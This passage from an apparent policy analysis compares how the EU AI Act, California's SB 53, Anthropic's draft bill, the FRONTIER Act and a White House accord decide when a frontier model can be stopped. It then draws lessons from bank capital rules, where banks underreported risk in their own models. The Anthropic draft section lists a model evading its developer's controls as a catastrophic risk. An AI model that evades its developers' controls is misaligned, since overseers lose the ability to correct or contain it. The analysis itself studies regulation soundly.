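- Carrying out the duties doesn't earn an exemption from them.
- If better methods make the threshold obsolete, the Commission can designate individual models at once and lower the figure for everyone later.
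- If nobody can test a large model, the provider can't easily rebut the presumption, so the duties apply.

An ordinary presumption helps only developers above the threshold. Designation also corrects this weakness, because Developer B, with its modest training run and fast research, could not escape the obligations merely by staying below the threshold. The Commission would have to find out about B first, though, since a provider below the threshold has no duty to notify it.

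The EU's system fits automated research less well. Annex XIII's criteria include autonomy but not how much a model speeds up AI research, and its measures of reach would miss a model with no outside users. The Act's preamble also excludes models that a company uses purely for internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and people's rights aren't affected. A company could argue that this covers a research agent it never sells. Even for a model within the Act's scope, the compute presumption triggers testing and safeguard requirements but doesn't limit the pace of research.

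### California's fixed definition

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, such a model. The law's heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

California's law doesn't let a developer above its compute threshold avoid obligations by arguing that its model is harmless, or let the state designate a dangerous model below the threshold. B's run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP would be five times the EU's threshold and half of California's. If B had never trained anything larger, it would have no obligations as a frontier developer in California, however fast its research was. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 would also fall below California's threshold individually, although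 Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained one model above it.

The two laws also count compute differently. According to the law-journal article, the EU's total includes compute used to generate artificial training data. California's definition expressly covers the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to the model. Suppose a company spends 6 × 10^25 FLOP on pretraining, 10^25 on reinforcement learning and 5 × 10^25 on generating data. The EU method gives a total of 1.2 × 10^26. A company using California's list could leave out the compute spent on generating data and report 7 × 10^25. Two regulators with the same ceiling could therefore disagree about whether a developer had exceeded it, even before either looked at a capability test.

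The fixed definition is easy to apply and hard to manipulate with selective test results, but only the legislature can change it. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology is to recommend updates each year. That may be fast enough for a law that mainly requires disclosure, but a ceiling meant to restrain automated research would need faster correction.

### Who decides

The American proposals of 2026 differ most in who can stop a model and what they must prove. On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come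 from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

Because this test concerns expected harm rather than measured capability, a company would not fail it just because its research had become five times as fast. The Department of Commerce would have to connect the faster research to an imminent disaster of one of the listed kinds. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, says other provisions in the draft handle the risks of automated research, and counts them among its improvements on the main rival bill.

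A federal court would decide whether to block the model. Commerce would have to make its own detailed case, and the court would settle every question "without deference" to Commerce or to outside evaluators. The court would also have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

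The draft leaves Commerce with little power over metrics. Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Evaluators would certify themselves, and the companies they assess could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects evaluators to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". If two evaluators disagreed about a model, Commerce would have no official method for choosing between them.

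Anthropic has some reason to want a court involved. Hashim sees the draft as the work of a company that "a capricious executive branch" has already targeted, and a contested capability estimate, like the risk estimates in the AI Futures Project's plan, is easier to abuse politically than a compute count. But a court would also struggle to judge such an estimate. Judges can use records to decide whether a run exceeded 10^26 FLOP, but to decide whether a model will soon cause a catastrophe, they would have to settle a scientific dispute while the model stayed in use.

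Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would rewrite part of its draft bill. The draft also left out limits on the pace of AI development. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said these ideas were so new that the company was still working out whether and how to turn them into policy language. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this explanation in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, but thinks that circulating such weak terms gave Congress a bad starting point.

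The main rival bill is the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sponsored by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House referred it to two committees on 23 July. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The FRONTIER Act uses California's 10^26 definition of a frontier model and adds financial tests. A company with a frontier model must hire a licensed evaluator if, over three years, it has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI. Like total research compute, spending is probably a better guide to automated research than the size of one run. But a company with no run above 10^26 would be outside the bill however much it spent.

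Under the bill, a new under secretary of commerce could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. This official would have to set it at the level that best covers dangerous models, taking account of more efficient methods. That would often require a lower threshold, which the official would have no power to set. The review every two years would be limited to whether an increase was warranted. The bill therefore has no remedy for the obsolete ceiling, whereas the EU has two such remedies.

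The bill doesn't prescribe a capability metric. To be licensed, evaluators would have to propose their own benchmarks and methods, explain how they would keep them up to date, and get the under secretary's approval. The under secretary would have to revoke the licence if new technology made the methods obsolete. Two licensed evaluators could still use different tests, and a company might hire the one it expected to be more lenient. The under secretary could order another assessment to check the findings.

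The secretary of commerce would have the final say within the government. If a frontier model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the secretary could suspend its development, release or internal use. Because the power covers internal use, it could apply to research agents that never leave the company. The bill's definition of catastrophe uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion, and again doesn't list faster AI research as a danger in itself. The secretary could not suspend a model below 10^26 FLOP unless it was a modified version of one already under an order.

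According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and the secretary needs a fresh finding to renew a final one. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court. The restriction applies during the dispute, unlike under Anthropic's draft. A company that ignored an order would face fines of up to $10 million per violation per day, and deliberate violations would be crimes. The criminal penalty may matter more than the fines, since Anthropic spent more than $100 million a day on computing alone in the third quarter of 2026.

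A failed test would not prevent an emergency order. The secretary must apply any relevant official methods the department has published, but can act on other evidence if there are none. This lets the government respond to a danger that nobody yet knows how to measure, but it also gives a secretary who wants more discretion a reason never to publish a method.

On 29 September, before Politico published Anthropic's draft, President Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes an agreement to adopt "robust internal controls", have an outside auditor check them, and set up a board committee to review the auditors' reports. The commitments include no compute ceiling and no capability level at which a company must stop. The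 accord leaves open whether its steps will later become law. Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people would oversee it.

| Text | Who can stop a model | What they need | Who chooses the capability measurements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | the Commission, by ordering a provider to restrict or withdraw it | evidence of a serious systemic risk or a breach of duties | the Commission, using Annex XIII to designate models |
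| SB 53 | nobody, though the state can seek fines | a breach of the law | each developer, in its own framework |
| FRONTIER Act | the secretary of commerce, subject to court review | a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk for a final order | licensed evaluators, with government approval |
| Anthropic's draft | a federal court, if Commerce asks | proof of imminent catastrophic risk | no government standard |
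| White House accord | each company | its own decision | no metric in the steps described above |

Altman has since tried to use the accord to settle what companies should measure. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes him as saying that the companies agreed in the accord to establish safety standards and best practices, and that talks about perplexity could help. The blog complained on 30 November that Anthropic had not named an alternative metric. Within a week, Kaplan published several alternatives, along with his objections to relying on pretraining loss. So two signatories disagreed about what to measure, and neither had to accept the other's metric.

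## A precedent from bank regulation

After the financial crisis of 2007–09, regulators put large banks under two limits. The first depends on how risky a bank's assets are, often by the bank's own estimate. The second is a cruder backstop that depends only on the total size of those assets. Lending differs from AI research in ways that matter, but banks have worked under both limits for years, so there is evidence of how they responded.

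### Risk weights and the leverage ratio

Both limits concern capital, the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners instead of depositors and other lenders. When loans go bad, the owners lose their money first, so a bank with more capital can survive larger losses. Owners expect a higher return than depositors do, so capital is expensive and banks generally want to hold less of it than regulators would like.

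The Basel Committee, where bank supervisors from 28 jurisdictions agree on common standards, used fixed risk weights in its first rules. A typical business loan counted at 100% of its value, a mortgage at 50% and a rich country's government bonds at zero. A bank added up its weighted assets and needed capital worth a set percentage of the total. The next version, Basel II, let large banks calculate many of the weights with their own models, if their supervisors approved. The models estimate how likely a borrower is to default and how much the bank would then lose. Lower estimates reduce the weights, and therefore the amount of capital the bank needs.

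*The leverage ratio, risk-taking and bank stability* (Acosta Smith, Grill and Lang, 2017) reports that before the financial crisis many banks had borrowed far too much while their risk-based capital ratios looked strong. The median large European bank had assets worth about 33 times its common equity, so a 3% fall in the value of those assets would have wiped out nearly all of that equity.

In December 2009 the Basel Committee proposed adding a leverage ratio. It requires capital of at least 3% of a bank's total exposure, regardless of risk. Total exposure is roughly the bank's assets plus some of its off-balance-sheet commitments. A bank must meet whichever requirement is higher.

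Suppose two banks each have $100 billion of assets, and the risk-based rule requires capital equal to 8.5% of weighted assets. Bank A mostly owns mortgages and government bonds, while Bank B mostly lends to businesses.

| | Bank A | Bank B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average risk weight | 20% | 70% |
| Capital under the risk-based rule | $1.7 billion | $5.95 billion |
| Capital under the leverage ratio | $3 billion | $3 billion |
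| Governing limit | leverage ratio | risk-based rule |

The two requirements are equal at an average risk weight of about 35%. Bank A can therefore swap safe assets for riskier ones, up to that level, without needing more capital. Bank B has a reason to make its models more optimistic, because it would need $1.7 billion less capital if they gave an average weight of 50% instead of 70%. The leverage ratio wouldn't limit this reduction until B's average weight fell to about 35%, and by then its requirement would have halved.

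### Evidence that banks gamed their models

*The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) used records of individual German loans to test whether banks took advantage of this freedom. It found that banks systematically underreported risk, and that those with the most to gain did so more. Large banks benefited at the expense of smaller ones.

An earlier version of *The limits of model-based regulation* shows the size of the error. Germany introduced the model-based approach in stages, which allowed a comparison between loans made under it and other loans. The banks' models predicted default rates 0.5 to 1 percentage point below the actual rates. Loans made under the model-based approach defaulted more often and caused larger losses, yet had significantly lower risk weights. Banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that the banks knew about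 the extra risk. Underreporting was greater where banks gained more from it. An honest bank could underpredict defaults in a recession if it built its model on data from good years, but that wouldn't explain this pattern.

Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, avoided the problem of differing borrowers by studying syndicated loans, in which several banks lend jointly to the same company. Each bank reports its own estimate of that company's risk, so the estimates should be similar, but banks with less capital reported lower risk. The result held after Plosser and Santos allowed for lasting differences between banks, and it was stronger for large, risky and opaque loans. In an earlier version of the paper, they found differences of up to one percentage point in the estimated probability of default across a bank's portfolio.

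The low-capital banks' estimates also explained the loans' interest rates less well, which suggests that those estimates contained less information. A regulator therefore got the least reliable estimates from the banks it had most reason to worry about.

### What happened when regulators added the backstop

The main worry about the leverage ratio was that banks like A would take more risk. Acosta Smith and colleagues tested this on 655 EU banks from 2005 to 2014. They compared banks whose leverage ratios were below 3% with the rest, before and after the December 2009 announcement. The low-ratio banks raised their risk-weighted assets, as a share of total assets, by 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points more than they otherwise would have, a small shift given that the share averaged about 50% across all the banks. The low-ratio banks also raised their leverage ratios by about 0.4 to 1.1 points more,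 a large change for a bank starting below 3%.

To see which effect mattered more, Acosta Smith and colleagues used 252 cases of bank distress, including failures, forced mergers and state rescues, to estimate how likely distress was at different levels of capital and risk. They then simulated raising every low-ratio bank to 3% while its risk-weighted share rose by two points. The average probability of distress fell by 86%. With a six-point rise, it fell by 69%. It fell by 48% if banks took as much extra risk as they could before the risk-based rule became the tighter limit again, although that estimate was only weakly significant.

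The risk-based rule helps produce this result by limiting how much extra risk a bank can take under the leverage ratio. But the leverage ratio was not yet legally binding during the study, so the method relies on banks having adjusted early. The study also measures risk with risk weights, which banks underreport, so the true increase in risk could have been larger.

The UK evidence is more reassuring about risk-taking. Fatouh, Giansante and Ongena (2023), in *Leverage ratio, risk-based capital requirements, and risk-taking in the United Kingdom*, found that banks subject to the leverage ratio did not take on riskier assets than a comparison group, and slightly reduced their leverage. The price of insuring their debt against default also fell relative to that of the comparison group, so investors seem to have thought them safer.

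A backstop may also lead firms to measure themselves more honestly. Acosta Smith and colleagues cite a 2008 model by the economist Blum in which a capital requirement that ignores risk gives banks less reason to hide their true risk. In the example, B gains nothing by reporting an average weight below 35%.

### How the backstop came to govern

In 2014 US regulators set stricter leverage ratio requirements for the largest banks. The parent companies needed a ratio of 5% in total to avoid limits on dividends and bonuses, and their insured bank subsidiaries needed 6% to count as well capitalised.

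Meanwhile, the supply of very safe assets grew. US government debt held outside the Federal Reserve rose from $10 trillion in 2014 to $24 trillion in 2024. Treasury securities have a risk weight of zero, so a bank that borrows $20 billion to buy them needs no extra capital under the risk-based rule, but needs $1 billion more under a 5% leverage ratio.

This problem became urgent in March 2020, when trading in Treasuries seized up and the main dealers were reluctant to buy more. On 1 April the Federal Reserve temporarily let parent companies exclude Treasuries and their deposits at the Fed from the leverage calculation. Regulators offered bank subsidiaries a similar exclusion in May. Both exclusions expired as planned on 31 March 2021.

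The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2025) estimates that from mid-2021 to the end of 2024, the leverage ratio was the governing requirement 60% of the time, on average, for seven of the eight largest US banking groups. For their main bank subsidiaries, the figure was 87%.

The new rule replaces the parent companies' fixed two-point buffer with half of a surcharge that reflects how much damage the bank's failure would do to the financial system. A parent with a 2% surcharge now needs a leverage ratio of 4% instead of 5%. Bank subsidiaries need at most 4%, down from 6%. The change took effect in April 2026, but banks could adopt it from January. The rule cuts the leverage requirement by an average of 23% for the parent companies and 37% for their main subsidiaries. The parents' overall requirements should stay near their old level, because the risk-based rule still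 applies.

Supporters, including most large banks and trade associations, argued that a leverage ratio encourages risk-taking when it is always the binding requirement. A bank must hold as much capital for a Treasury bond as for a risky loan that pays more, so it prefers the loan. The ratio also stops a bank from growing even in safe business, which could leave it unable to buy Treasuries in the next panic. One commenter said regulators had underestimated how much the supply of safe assets would grow.

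Opponents replied that the risk weights understated the assets' risk, since Treasuries lose value when interest rates rise. They expected banks to use the freed capital for dividends or riskier activities, such as lending to hedge funds. Some saw little evidence that the old rule had held back Treasury trading. One argued that a leverage requirement must sometimes be the binding limit to be effective. Others objected to using a risk-based surcharge to set a limit meant to ignore risk.

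This last objection is only partly right. The surcharge depends on things like a bank's size and its connections to other banks, not on the bank's own estimates of whether borrowers will repay. The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC also rejected requests to exclude Treasuries permanently. Some commenters had feared that such an exclusion would lead to requests for more. Lowering the limit for all the largest banks kept the limit simple but gave up some protection against mistakes in the risk weights.

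In Britain, the leverage ratio became tighter partly by accident. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2026) explains that in 2019 officials raised the normal level of a risk-based buffer from 1% to 2% and decided to reduce other risk-based requirements to offset it. A leverage buffer tied to that buffer rose too, but they made no offsetting cut to other leverage requirements. Average risk weights were also falling, which made the leverage ratio more likely to determine how much capital banks needed. Some of the fall reflected safer lending, but complex and opaque lending had also grown, and the Bank considers the leverage ratio particularly useful for such loans.

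In July 2026 the Bank of England therefore proposed keeping both limits and adjusting the crude one, the leverage ratio. The basic minimum would fall from 3.25% to 3%, and a new 0.25% buffer, which officials could remove in a crisis, would make up the difference. The Bank would also abolish the buffer that had risen by accident. Together with changes to the Bank's stress tests, these proposals would lower the leverage ratio that large banks need by about 0.2 percentage points in aggregate.

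### The output floor

In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed on a third device, the output floor, which limits how much a bank's models can reduce its requirement. The bank calculates its risk-weighted assets twice, once with its models and once with standard weights set by regulators. If the model-based total is less than 72.5% of the standard total, the bank must use 72.5% of the standard total instead.

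Suppose the standard weights give Bank B $80 billion of weighted assets, which means it needs $6.8 billion of capital. Its own models give $70 billion of weighted assets, and it can use that figure because it is above the floor of $58 billion. If the bank made its models more optimistic until they gave $35 billion, the floor would apply and it would still need $4.93 billion of capital. Under the leverage ratio alone, it would need only $3 billion of capital.

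The output floor is therefore much better than the leverage ratio at catching a bank like B, whose assets are fairly risky. But it depends on the standard weights being right. If the standard weight for a government bond is zero, 72.5% of that is still zero, and only the leverage ratio requires any capital for the bond.

### What carries over to AI research

The evidence on self-measurement is the most useful for AI. A developer close to a capability trigger is in a similar position to a bank short of capital, because a small change in its estimate could spare it expensive duties. Regulators should check those developers most carefully. They could also copy Plosser and Santos's method by asking several companies to run their research tests on the same public model and seeing whose scores are consistently low.

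A version of the output floor could limit how far a company's own estimate lowers the official figure. If a standard outside assessment put a developer's research speed-up at 2.8 and the floor were 72.5% of that, the official figure would be at least 2.03. A trigger set at 2 would then be met whatever the company reported. This would require a standard assessment that regulators trust, which AI research doesn't yet have.

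Regulators should also expect that which limit binds will change over time. A research share cap meant as a backstop might become the binding limit as agents grow more useful and companies want to give them more chips. A company at the cap could still switch its research chips from cautious projects to the agents most likely to speed up their successors, just as Bank A can switch to riskier loans without holding more capital. A capability trigger would then have to limit the extra risk, as the risk-based rule does for banks.

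Bank capital absorbs even losses that nobody foresaw, which is why the simulated banks became safer despite taking more risk. A compute ceiling can slow the development of a dangerous model, but it doesn't absorb the damage if the model gets out of control. We therefore can't use the 86% fall in bank distress to estimate how much a ceiling would reduce the danger from AI.

Bank regulators also have advantages that AI regulators would lack. Supervisors license banks, can inspect them on site and decide whether to approve their models. Accounting rules settle most of what counts as an asset, whereas companies and auditors could argue at length about what counts as capabilities research. Banks also have a long record of losses, so economists can compare predicted defaults with real ones. Researchers can check an estimated research speed-up against later progress, but they have no comparable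 record of AI catastrophes for testing estimates of catastrophic risk. Banks underreported risk despite all these checks, so AI developers might well do the same under weaker ones.

The US leverage ratio became tighter over time because banks accumulated safe assets, whereas a fixed FLOP ceiling becomes looser as methods improve. If regulators leave these crude limits unchanged, the leverage ratio may restrict harmless business, but the FLOP ceiling may allow increasingly dangerous models.
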